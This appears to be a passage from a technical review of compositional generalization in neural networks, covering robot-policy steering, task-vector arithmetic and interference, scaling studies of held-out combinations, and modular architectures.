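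A simulator checks which of these attempts succeed. The program keeps 30 to 40 successes per task, writes matching instructions by recombining the old ones, and uses both for ordinary fine-tuning. Success for π0.5 rose from 35.5% to 88.2% on one set of new combinations and from 46.6% to 95.6% on another. For π0, success on the two sets was 2.0% and 16.0% with neither steering nor training on the generated data, 81.0% and 85.0% with steering alone, and 85.9% and 90.5% after the training.

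The steering result seems more interesting than the retraining result. The generated demonstrations apparently cover the same combinations as the test, so the retrained model no longer faces new ones. Steering uses no such training, and its success suggests that π0 already contained usable parts that an ordinary instruction did not combine. The π0.5 scores on the four original task sets are identical to one decimal before and after the extra training, which is unlikely for a retrained model. The π0 scores on two original sets fell by one to three points.

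The table compares methods for improving π0.5 on new combinations. The starting scores differ because the tests differ, so the final scores don't show which method works best.

| Repair | What changes | What it requires | Simulation, before and after | Real robot, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | the fine-tuning | skill labels and a fixed order of steps | 8.4% → 84.2% | 15% → 72% |
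| ReGuide | the program around the model | positions of objects | 39.0% → 94.5% | 15% → 90% |
| Composed actions | the training data | a simulator that can check success | 35.5% → 88.2%; 46.6% → 95.6% | not tested |

Each repair adds information about how the tasks divide into parts. All three reuse skills that a pretrained model had learned, so they don't show that pretraining is useless for composition. They do show that a high score on demonstrated tasks is weak evidence of success on new combinations, as SCAN had shown for small networks.

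### Adding one set of weights to another

Plan vectors and Li's task vectors are inputs to a network or signals inside it. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) applied arithmetic to the weights instead. If a pretrained model has weights θ₀, and fine-tuning on a task changes them to θ₁, the task vector is τ = θ₁ − θ₀. Adding τ to θ₀ gives the fine-tuned model. Adding the task vectors of several tasks to θ₀ gives one model that is meant to do all of them without further training.

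If a model has three weights, (1.0, 0.5, −0.2), fine-tuning it to recognise cars might give (1.3, 0.5, −0.2), and fine-tuning a copy of the original to recognise handwritten digits might give (1.0, 0.1, −0.2). Subtracting the original weights from each gives the task vectors (0.3, 0, 0) and (0, −0.4, 0). Adding both vectors to the original weights gives a merged model, (1.3, 0.1, −0.2), that keeps both changes. If the digits vector had been (−0.3, −0.4, 0), the first weight would have returned to 1.0, and the merged model would have lost the change that helped it recognise cars.

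Ilharco and colleagues tested task vector addition on image classifiers. According to their figures, as cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), adding two task vectors kept an average of 98.9% of the specialised models' performance, while adding all eight kept 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for one model trained on all eight tasks together.

The vectors must also come from models that started with the same pretrained weights, because a given weight in one network has no counterpart in a network with a different design. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, avoid this limit by recording how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, measured as the similarity between each image and each text label in a set. This table of changes has the same shape for every model, so tables from different models can be added and then turned into an edit to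 a third model. Adding tables for two tasks from two other models gave 74% to 80% of the gain from the third model's own tables.

### When addition succeeds

The usual condition for successful addition is that each task vector affects only its own kind of input. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this weight disentanglement. Let D₁ to D_T be the sets of inputs that belong to the T tasks, with no overlap between them, and let f(x; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ for input x. For any strengths αₜ within some range, the condition is

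f(x; θ₀ + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) if x is in Dᵢ, and f(x; θ₀) if x is in none of the sets.

In the example, the merged model should give the same answer as the cars model for a photograph of a car, and the same answer as the pretrained model for a photograph of neither a car nor a digit. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is equivalent to saying that task arithmetic works, so it is more a definition of success than an explanation of it.

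A partial explanation comes from small changes in weights. Close to θ₀, a model's output changes roughly in proportion to the change in its weights:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·τ.

The effects of two task vectors then add up. The merged model handles pictures of cars correctly as long as the digits vector τ has almost no effect on them, meaning that ∇f(x; θ₀)·τ is close to zero. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that CLIP, a pretrained image model, came close to meeting this condition within a small region around its pretrained weights. Forcing a model to be exactly linear makes the effects add more cleanly, but such models lost several points of accuracy on the six individual tasks in *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026).

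Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, apply the same condition to text. Suppose a base model copies a string, a second model also replaces A with B, and a third also replaces C with D. They combine the models' probabilities for the next letter as

p(next) ∝ p₁(next) · p₂(next) / p_base(next).

Where the input has an A, the third model behaves exactly like the base, so their probabilities cancel and the second model determines the output. Where the input has a C, the third model determines the output. The combined system therefore makes both replacements.

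Real tasks do not divide so neatly. Kumar and colleagues combined a mathematics version and a coding version of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, in this way. The combination scored 30.5% on a coding test, against 24.4% for the coding version alone, but 41.2% on a mathematics test, against 50.2% for the mathematics version alone. Combining more than two specialised versions sharply reduced the quality of the output. The method adds the models' outputs without changing their weights, so every model has to run for each word generated.

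### Measuring interference between two task vectors

In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (August 2026), Zhu, Li and Cai used the same formula to measure interference between task vectors. It predicts what a merged model would output if its two task vectors did not affect each other. Suppose the base model gives two next words probabilities of 50% and 50%. With the coding vector alone they become 80% and 20%, and with a safety vector alone 60% and 40%. The formula predicts 86% and 14% for the merged model. If the merged model instead gives 70% and 30%, the two vectors have interfered.

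Zhu and colleagues divided the distance between the actual and predicted probabilities by the distance between the merged model and the base. They averaged both distances over many prompts and 36 combinations of strengths. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on four tasks, and later on two more, with three training runs each.

In the 1.5-billion-weight model on coding prompts, adding a random vector to the coding vector gave an interference ratio below 0.5%. Adding the mathematics vector gave 2.5%, and adding the safety vector gave 8.5%. The gap between the safety and mathematics ratios was about 6 points on coding prompts and 7.6 points on general instructions, but only 0.1 on mathematics prompts, so a single score for how well two tasks mix would have missed the effect of the prompt.

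Zhu and colleagues predicted before training that vectors for summarisation and translation would interfere more with safety and general instructions than with mathematics. On average, all eight comparisons came out as predicted. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the design allowed only twelve arrangements of the labels, so a perfect result had a one-in-twelve chance of occurring by luck. The predictions were right half the time on coding prompts alone and 37.5% of the time on mathematics prompts alone.

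The most useful finding is that developers who test a merged model only in its training format could miss interference that appears when a user types a plain prompt. On 60 public coding prompts, the gap between coding-plus-safety and coding-plus-mathematics was 6.9 points. Putting the same prompts into the instruction template from fine-tuning reduced the gap to 0.3 points. The researchers expected a different chat template to hide the gap too, but it rose to 12.5 points. Tests that run the model's code were inconclusive because their margins of error included both no difference and a moderate one.

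*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) adds that the instruction wrapper suppresses the visible effect of interference but leaves the interference inside the network. It concludes that output measurements do not track whether a merge collapses, so the ratio poorly predicts whether a merged model will fail.

Measurements on the weights have their own problems. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) defines interference as disagreement between task vectors at each weight. If two vectors change a weight by 0.3 and −0.3, their average is zero and the disagreement is the largest possible for changes of that size. If both change it by 0.3, the disagreement is zero, so by this definition identical vectors never interfere. But Zhu and colleagues found their highest ratio on coding prompts, 9.3%, when they added vectors from two training runs on the same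 task. Part of the difference comes from the merging method. Averaging two similar vectors leaves the change about the same size, whereas adding them roughly doubles it and moves the model further from the region where effects add up. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, summaries of the weights also failed to predict which new pairs would interfere.

Forecasts that use the model's behaviour may do better. The method in *Watch Where You Linearize* estimates how each task vector changes the model's outputs. It ranked all 57 possible merges of two or more tasks from a set of six, and its ranking agreed closely with the merged models' actual accuracy.

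### Trained to add or found to add

People add both plan vectors and task vectors to combine tasks, and both are differences. A plan vector describes a stretch of behaviour and is an input to a policy whose weights stay fixed. The sum of two plan vectors specifies that the agent should do both tasks in one episode. A task vector is instead a change to the network's weights. Adding two task vectors to a model should let it do either task when given the relevant input, but the sum doesn't specify that it should do one after the other.

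Arithmetic has different effects on plan vectors and task vectors. Twice the plan vector for felling a tree represents felling two trees, whereas doubling the task vector for recognising cars moves the model twice as far from its pretrained weights, which may well make it worse at recognising cars. A negative plan vector represents undoing a task in the world, such as taking a cube back out of a box. Subtracting a task vector makes the model worse at a task or removes a behaviour, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting too much can also damage general abilities.

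Plan vectors and task vectors also add for different reasons. Devin and colleagues trained their encoder with a loss that rewards addition. Ilharco and colleagues found that the original task vectors add without being trained to, and later work has tried to establish when this happens. Li's steering vectors are similar to task vectors in this respect, since they come from a model trained only to imitate. Temporal representation alignment is closer to plan vectors because its loss is designed to shape the representation, but that loss rewards similarity between successive goals, and the method never adds them.

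The gap between the two approaches is narrowing. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proposes constructing task vectors so that they interfere less, in effect training them to be added together. This is less convenient than the original method in one respect, because it cannot help with models already fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

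## Why a general network can learn reusable parts without being built from them

Ordinary task vectors can be added to combine tasks, and steering made π0 carry out combinations that a plain instruction did not. In both cases, the network contained reusable parts even though it was not built from modules. How a network learns such parts, or fails to, is easiest to study in artificial tasks, where researchers know every part and choose which combinations to train on.

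### Learning from a small share of the combinations

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether an ordinary network can learn a family of tasks with shared parts if the network and its training data are large enough. Their main family has M modules, and each task combines up to K of them. A module is a 16 × 16 table of weights, Θₘ. A task gives each of its modules a strength zₘ between 0.5 and 1, adds the tables together, and uses the sum as the weights of a small network:

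y = Ω σ(Σₘ zₘΘₘ x).

Here x is a list of 16 numbers, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a fixed table of numbers, the same for every task, used to produce the 16 outputs. There are 906,192 ways to choose six of the 32 modules.

The learner is a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the layer below. It has no modules or layout. It receives x and a description of the task and learns to output y. Redhardt and colleagues trained it on some of the tasks and tested it on the rest. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

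The network solved the held-out tasks once the task family was large enough, in some cases after training on only a small fraction of the family. The number of training tasks it needed to reach an R² of 0.95 grew much more slowly than the number of tasks in the family. Larger networks also did better when they had enough data, even though they had more capacity to memorise the training tasks.

The form of the task description mattered little. On held-out tasks that combined up to three of 16 modules, R² was 1.00 when the description was a list of strengths or an instruction such as "use module A and module B", and 0.95 to 0.98 when a nonlinear function had scrambled the list. It was 0.97 when the network received only worked examples of the task, similar to Lake's support sets, although this network had no special memory. In a second family of tasks, where an agent in a grid world has to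 satisfy several preferences at once, accuracy was 92% with simple descriptions and 82–84% with scrambled ones.

### Why a compact solution exists

A network that memorised every combination would have to grow with the number of combinations. Going from 32 to 64 modules, still taken six at a time, multiplies the number of selections by about 83. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can instead approximate the whole family to within an error ε using a number of units on the order of M + 1/√ε, so doubling the modules roughly doubles the size at most. Their proof builds such a network:

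1. The first layer mixes the modules. For each pair of an input i and a hidden unit h, it computes the combined weight w = Σₘ zₘΘₘ,ᵢ,ₕ. This is a weighted sum of the task description, which a layer of a network computes anyway. An extra module adds one term to each sum.
2. The next layers multiply each combined weight by its input. A network of this type cannot multiply exactly, but wx = ((w + x)² − (w − x)²)/4, and a chain of straight segments can approximate a square. Between 0 and 1, 500 segments keep the error in the square to one in a million. This step does not depend on the number of modules.
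3. The last layers add up the products, apply σ, and use Ω to produce the output.

The small solution works because it computes the combination instead of looking it up. The theorem doesn't show that training will find this solution, and Redhardt and colleagues leave that question open. They suggest that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that the small one becomes simpler relative to memorising as M grows. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly.

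The theorem also applies to only one way of combining parts, in which the modules' weights add up inside a small network. SCAN's commands combine parts differently, with "twice" operating on the result of another phrase.

### What the training tasks must cover

Success depended on which tasks were in the training set. Redhardt and colleagues identify two requirements for their task family. Every module must appear in training, and the training tasks must link all the modules together, so that no group of modules is always kept separate from the rest. The network did badly when either condition failed. It also did noticeably worse when a few modules appeared only rarely, perhaps because it could memorise the few tasks that used them. It had no problem when a few modules appeared much more often than the others.

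Any learner needs links as well as examples of every module, as a small example shows. Suppose a task network has one input x and outputs the sum of its two hidden units. Module a puts a weight of 1 on the first unit, so on its own it outputs σ(x). Module b puts a weight of −1 on one of the units, so on its own it outputs σ(−x), whichever unit that is. If b uses the first unit, the two weights cancel when a and b are combined at equal strength, and the output is always 0. If b uses the second unit, the output is σ(x) + σ(−x), which is 3 when x is 3 or −3. A learner that has seen a and b only separately cannot know which output is right, however many examples it has.

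By this standard, SCAN's "add jump" split leaves out information a learner needs. "Jump" appears in training only by itself, so no training example links it to "twice" or "around right". People still understand "jump twice" because they assume that a new verb behaves like other verbs. Lake's meta-training taught the network that assumption, and pretraining on text probably supplies the links. Much of the disagreement over SCAN can be read as being about where this information should come from.

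### More images or more combinations

In real images, nobody can list all the parts or guarantee that training covers them. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied a controlled version of the problem. Each image has two labelled properties, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values. Each value appears in training with k values of the other property, and the test uses the remaining combinations. The networks have to identify the values of both properties.

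A standard image network trained with three values per property and two combinations per value was almost perfect on familiar combinations. Its accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78% on new combinations. The drop was much smaller for some other properties, and the smallest was 3%, for orientation in one dataset.

Uselis and colleagues then trained the networks on up to four times as many images of the same combinations, but accuracy on new combinations remained 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. Using more combinations, or more values for each property, helped a great deal. The comparison favored the networks, because the researchers chose the best version of each by its score on the test. D'Amario and colleagues also found that ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not help module networks.

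As the share of combinations in training rose, the networks' internal features changed in three stages:

- Below about 10%, the features did not reliably identify even the individual properties, and accuracy on new combinations was at chance.
- From about 25% to 75%, a simple classifier could read each property from the features, and accuracy on new combinations reached 60–80%.
- Above about 75%, the vector for an image was close to the sum of a vector for its colour and a vector for its shape. Accuracy on new combinations passed 90% on most of the datasets.

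The additive form in the last stage is useful because it allows arithmetic. If each image's vector is a colour vector plus a shape vector, then

blue square = blue circle − red circle + red square.

The three combinations on the right-hand side determine a fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove that if features have exactly this form, and the property vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the rest. For ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. The chain of additions and subtractions also works only if the observed combinations are connected through shared colours and shapes. If red and blue appear only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars, no chain leads to a red triangle.

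The proof applies to a network that already has additive features. Learning those features from scratch required training on most of the combinations, whereas small fractions were enough for Redhardt and colleagues. One likely reason is that their network usually received a description of the parts, while an image network has to learn to identify them. If red things are nearly always square in training, the network can use "red" to predict "square", so training does little to separate the two. The families also differ in size. Three colours and three shapes give only nine combinations to learn from.

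Pretraining helped only partly. Uselis and colleagues kept the features of pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2 fixed and estimated the property vectors from two combinations per value. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but no model was close to perfect throughout. Large image collections also lack many combinations. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, most noun-adjective pairs never occur, including plausible ones such as "melted apple".

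### More questions for a network of fixed size

Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) found less favourable results for scale in an earlier study of language, *\*-CFQ* ("star-CFQ"). They extended the CFQ dataset with more examples and more rules. The largest versions have about 41 times as many examples as the original, and the widest rule set has 799 rules, compared with 412 in the base set. They trained a transformer of the same size, for the same number of steps, on each version.

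On random splits, errors fell as the training set grew and then levelled off. The widest rule set levelled off at about three times the error rate of the base set, so more data made up for only part of the added variety. New sentence structures increased errors more than new words did, although the new words allowed many more possible questions. COGS shows the same gap between lexical and structural generalization.

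With nearly 900,000 training examples, tests that required new combinations produced about ten times as many errors as a random split, even at a moderate compound divergence of 0.2. Errors on the harder splits were still falling at that point, while errors on the random split had levelled off, so more data helped most on the tests that relied most on new combinations.

Tsarkov and colleagues kept the network and the amount of computation fixed, and they suspect that this caused the levelling off. Redhardt and colleagues increased both the network size and the data, so the two results are compatible. The 2020 results show that data alone was not enough for a moderately sized transformer, but they are only weak evidence of how a much larger one would perform.

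### New sequences that are not new tasks

A network can also pass a test of new combinations without combining anything. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. One function sorts the letters, and another, called mode, returns the most frequent letter. Suppose "sort, then mode" is in training and "mode, then sort" is in the test. Both sequences always give the same answer, because sorting doesn't change which letter is most frequent and sorting a single letter does nothing. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence.

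Direct models learn to output only the final string, while step-by-step models also learn to write the result after each function. The direct models' success depended almost entirely on whether training included an equivalent sequence. On sequences of six functions, their accuracy was 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training and 4% when none did. When the functions were six random letter-substitution tables, hardly any two sequences were equivalent, and direct models got every new sequence of two to six functions wrong. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on the same test.

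The other factor is module coverage, which measures how closely the positions and neighbours of each function in the test match those in training. For example, a function that never came first in training may come first in the test. Accuracy fell steadily for both types of model as this mismatch grew. Step-by-step models also became unreliable when the test sequences were much longer or shorter than those in training.

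Pruthi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024, to predict the output of computer programs. It improved substantially on functions for which the fine-tuning data included a different program that did the same job, and very little on most others. The pattern held when they replaced the function names with random strings to check that the model was not just using the names. Because real programs differ in many ways, Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that the equivalent programs explain all of the improvement.

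Redhardt and colleagues' networks also output only a final answer, so they might have succeeded through equivalence. Their definition of a task family rules out exact duplicates, since different selections must give different functions, but it doesn't rule out similar tasks. A more important difference is probably that Redhardt and colleagues' modules add up in a single step, whereas Pruthi and colleagues' functions each need the result of the one before. A network that outputs only the final answer must compute that whole chain internally. Writing down intermediate results removes much of this difficulty, as least-to-most prompting did for SCAN.

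### The case for building modules in

Even if a plain network can learn reusable parts, it may need far more data than a network that starts with the right ones. Suppose ten values of each input are enough to describe a function with ten inputs. A learner that knows nothing else about the function has to consider 10¹⁰ combinations of values. If the learner knows that the function is a sum of ten functions of one input each, about a hundred measurements are enough.

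Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, turn this intuition into a theory. They consider tasks of the form

y(x) = (1/√k) Σⱼ yⱼ(Uⱼᵀx),

where x has m dimensions, and each of k modules yⱼ uses only a low-dimensional projection Uⱼᵀx of it. In their model, an ordinary network needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with m. For a modular network whose structure matches the task, the number does not depend on m at all. Experiments with ordinary networks on sums of sine waves broadly followed the predicted trends, though test error with few examples was higher than the theory predicts.

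This doesn't contradict Redhardt and colleagues, whose theorem limits the size of the network but not the number of examples it needs. They also acknowledge that architecture affects data efficiency, since they found that transformers needed fewer training tasks than multilayer perceptrons. In robotics, where each demonstration takes time, needing fewer examples could decide whether a method is usable. It matters less for text, where general data are plentiful.

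The theory makes the strong assumptions that a network's output is a linear function of its weights, that the task is a sum of modules, and that the network has the same form. Other researchers had found that building a network from modules is not enough in practice, so Boopathy and colleagues designed a learning rule to align the network's modules with those of the task. With that rule, the modular networks generalised better than other networks on the sine-wave task and on one built from several small photographs, including on new combinations.

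### Modules that fail to specialise

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, examined why the alignment is hard. Their data come from a known set of rules. In the simplest case, each example has two numbers and a label c that selects a rule, and the answer is αx₁ + βx₂, with different α and β for each rule. A modular network with one module per rule could give each module one rule to learn. They compared four designs:

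- The monolithic network is a single large network that receives everything.
- The modular network has one module per rule, and learns how much weight to give each module's answer from the whole input.
- The "operation only" version chooses the weights from the label c alone, so that the numbers cannot distract it.
- The "ground truth" version assigns each rule to its own module in advance.

The ground-truth version did best, so specialisation helped, especially when there were many rules. The ordinary modular network beat the monolithic one only slightly, and its modules often divided the work badly. In one example of what Mittal and colleagues call collapse, one module was never active and another handled two rules.

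This may happen because a module that is slightly better early in training receives more of the examples, improves faster than the others, and so receives still more. In the layout experiments on SQOOP, a network that started with the wrong arrangement of modules similarly tended to keep it.

Mittal and colleagues trained every network on unlimited fresh examples, so their experiments could not test whether modular networks need less data, as Boopathy and colleagues predict. The small margin between modular and monolithic networks therefore probably understates the value of modules when data are scarce. The failure to specialise is more worrying, because a shortage of data cannot explain it.

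*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that moderate separation between a network's sub-networks did not make them take on different functions. Only extremely sparse connections between them did, perhaps because the task required them to exchange just one bit of information.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training instead. The network has four inputs and four outputs, and each output depends on only one input. Four separate channels would be the obvious solution, but ordinary training does not find it, because a network can also mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later, and there are many more ways to do that.

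They added random noise to each unit in proportion to its activity, and separate channels appeared. Noise of a constant size had no such effect. In a network with one hidden layer, the noise adds an expected error of

ΔL = σₙ² Σ W² |h|^α,

where h is the activity of a hidden unit, W is a weight leaving it, σₙ sets the strength of the noise, and α determines how the noise depends on activity. If α is zero, activity drops out and only the size of the weights matters, so mixing the channels costs nothing extra. If α is 1 or 2, a unit that is active for several inputs at once adds to the error, and the network does better to keep the channels apart. Adding this term directly to the training loss worked too, without any noise.

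The number of examples needed for the channels to appear still grew exponentially with the number of separate inputs, so the method didn't save data while finding the modules. But when Qian and colleagues took networks that already had separate channels and trained them on new tasks, the networks learned from fewer examples and generalised well outside the range of their training data.

### Parts inside ordinary networks

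A network without built-in modules may still divide its work internally. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for such divisions in networks trained on a rule with two conditions, such as one shape being inside another and also in contact with it. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network until it was accurate on the full rule.
2. They kept its weights fixed and trained a mask that switches some of them off, so that the remaining weights would detect "inside" and ignore "contact".
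3. They tested the remaining subnetwork on both conditions separately. If the network is divided into parts, the subnetwork should succeed on "inside" and fail on "contact".

They found evidence of such subnetworks in networks not designed to be modular. Each subnetwork is a selection of individual weights, so it need not correspond to a layer or a block of neighbouring units.

The parts may also not show up in single units. Suppose two units carry two functions, the first as their sum and the second as their difference. Switching off either unit damages both functions, but removing the sum while keeping the difference damages only the first. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (October 2026), Saha, Bergen and Khosla searched for parts of this kind by sorting units into groups, or by applying either a rotation or a more flexible linear map to the space of unit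 activities before splitting it.

Saha and colleagues looked for separate parts in recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks from psychology, such as responding in the opposite direction to a signal or reporting which of two signals is stronger. Earlier researchers had concluded that one type of these networks had no modular structure. Saha and colleagues removed each candidate part and scored how selectively this damaged one task and spared the other, with zero meaning no separation. They also looked in Swin-Base, a pretrained image model, for separate parts for a picture's content and its artistic style. They scored this with a ratio that equals 1 when the two parts do not differ.

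| Method of finding the parts | Recurrent network, score | Swin-Base, content ratio | Swin-Base, style ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting units into groups | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| Flexible linear map | 0.47 | 5.3 | 16.1 |

Language models with up to 1.5 billion weights showed a similar separation between grammar and meaning, but the ResNet family of image models separated style only weakly. The evidence is strongest for the recurrent networks, because those are the only ones in which Saha and colleagues removed a part and measured the damage. For images and language, they checked whether each part grouped similar items together. Those results show that the information can be separated, but not that the network uses it separately.

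A flexible search might also create the parts it appears to find. Saha and colleagues report control experiments indicating that the structure was already in the networks. Even so, a network can have separate parts for two functions without those parts working in new combinations, and none of these tests measures whether they do.

### Reading the parts of a task from a network

Redhardt and colleagues more directly linked a network's internal structure to its ability to recombine modules. They trained a linear decoder, which computes weighted sums of a network's hidden activity, to recover the strength of each module in the current task, then tested it on held-out tasks. Across different amounts of training data, network sizes and task descriptions, the networks that solved new tasks were the ones from which the decoder could recover these strengths. When the network received only worked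 examples, the decoder failed on the raw input (an R² of −0.23) but succeeded on the third hidden layer (0.90), so the network had evidently computed the module strengths from the examples. Networks that failed on new tasks could lose this information in their deeper layers even when the input listed the modules explicitly.

They also tested four image generators on 27 families of prompts, such as "a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". A language model that can read images judged whether each picture had the right parts. Families whose parts were easier to decode from the generator's activity had higher success rates, with R² between 0.49 and 0.76 depending on the generator. This correlation could arise partly because some prompts are harder in every respect.

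Changing the structure during training is a better test of cause. An and Du did this by adding a term to the training loss that measures how well the vector for "jump twice" can be computed from the vector for "jump". This raised accuracy on new, longer commands (p = 0.023). Their measure is broader than the homomorphism loss, which makes plan vectors follow an addition rule, because it also allows other linear operations and small learned networks.

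An and Du's result calls for caution, partly because the correlation comes from varying the number of noise words in the training commands, and average accuracy changed only from about 47% to 42% over the whole range. In the version used as an extra training loss, a small network receives the vectors for "jump" and "twice" and has to predict their average. It could do this perfectly whatever the transformer had learned, so a lower error may not mean that the transformer's representations had become more compositional. The improvement may come partly from a general stabilising effect of the loss. Uselis and colleagues' evidence for additive structure is more convincing in this respect, because they measured it in networks whose training objective did not reward it.
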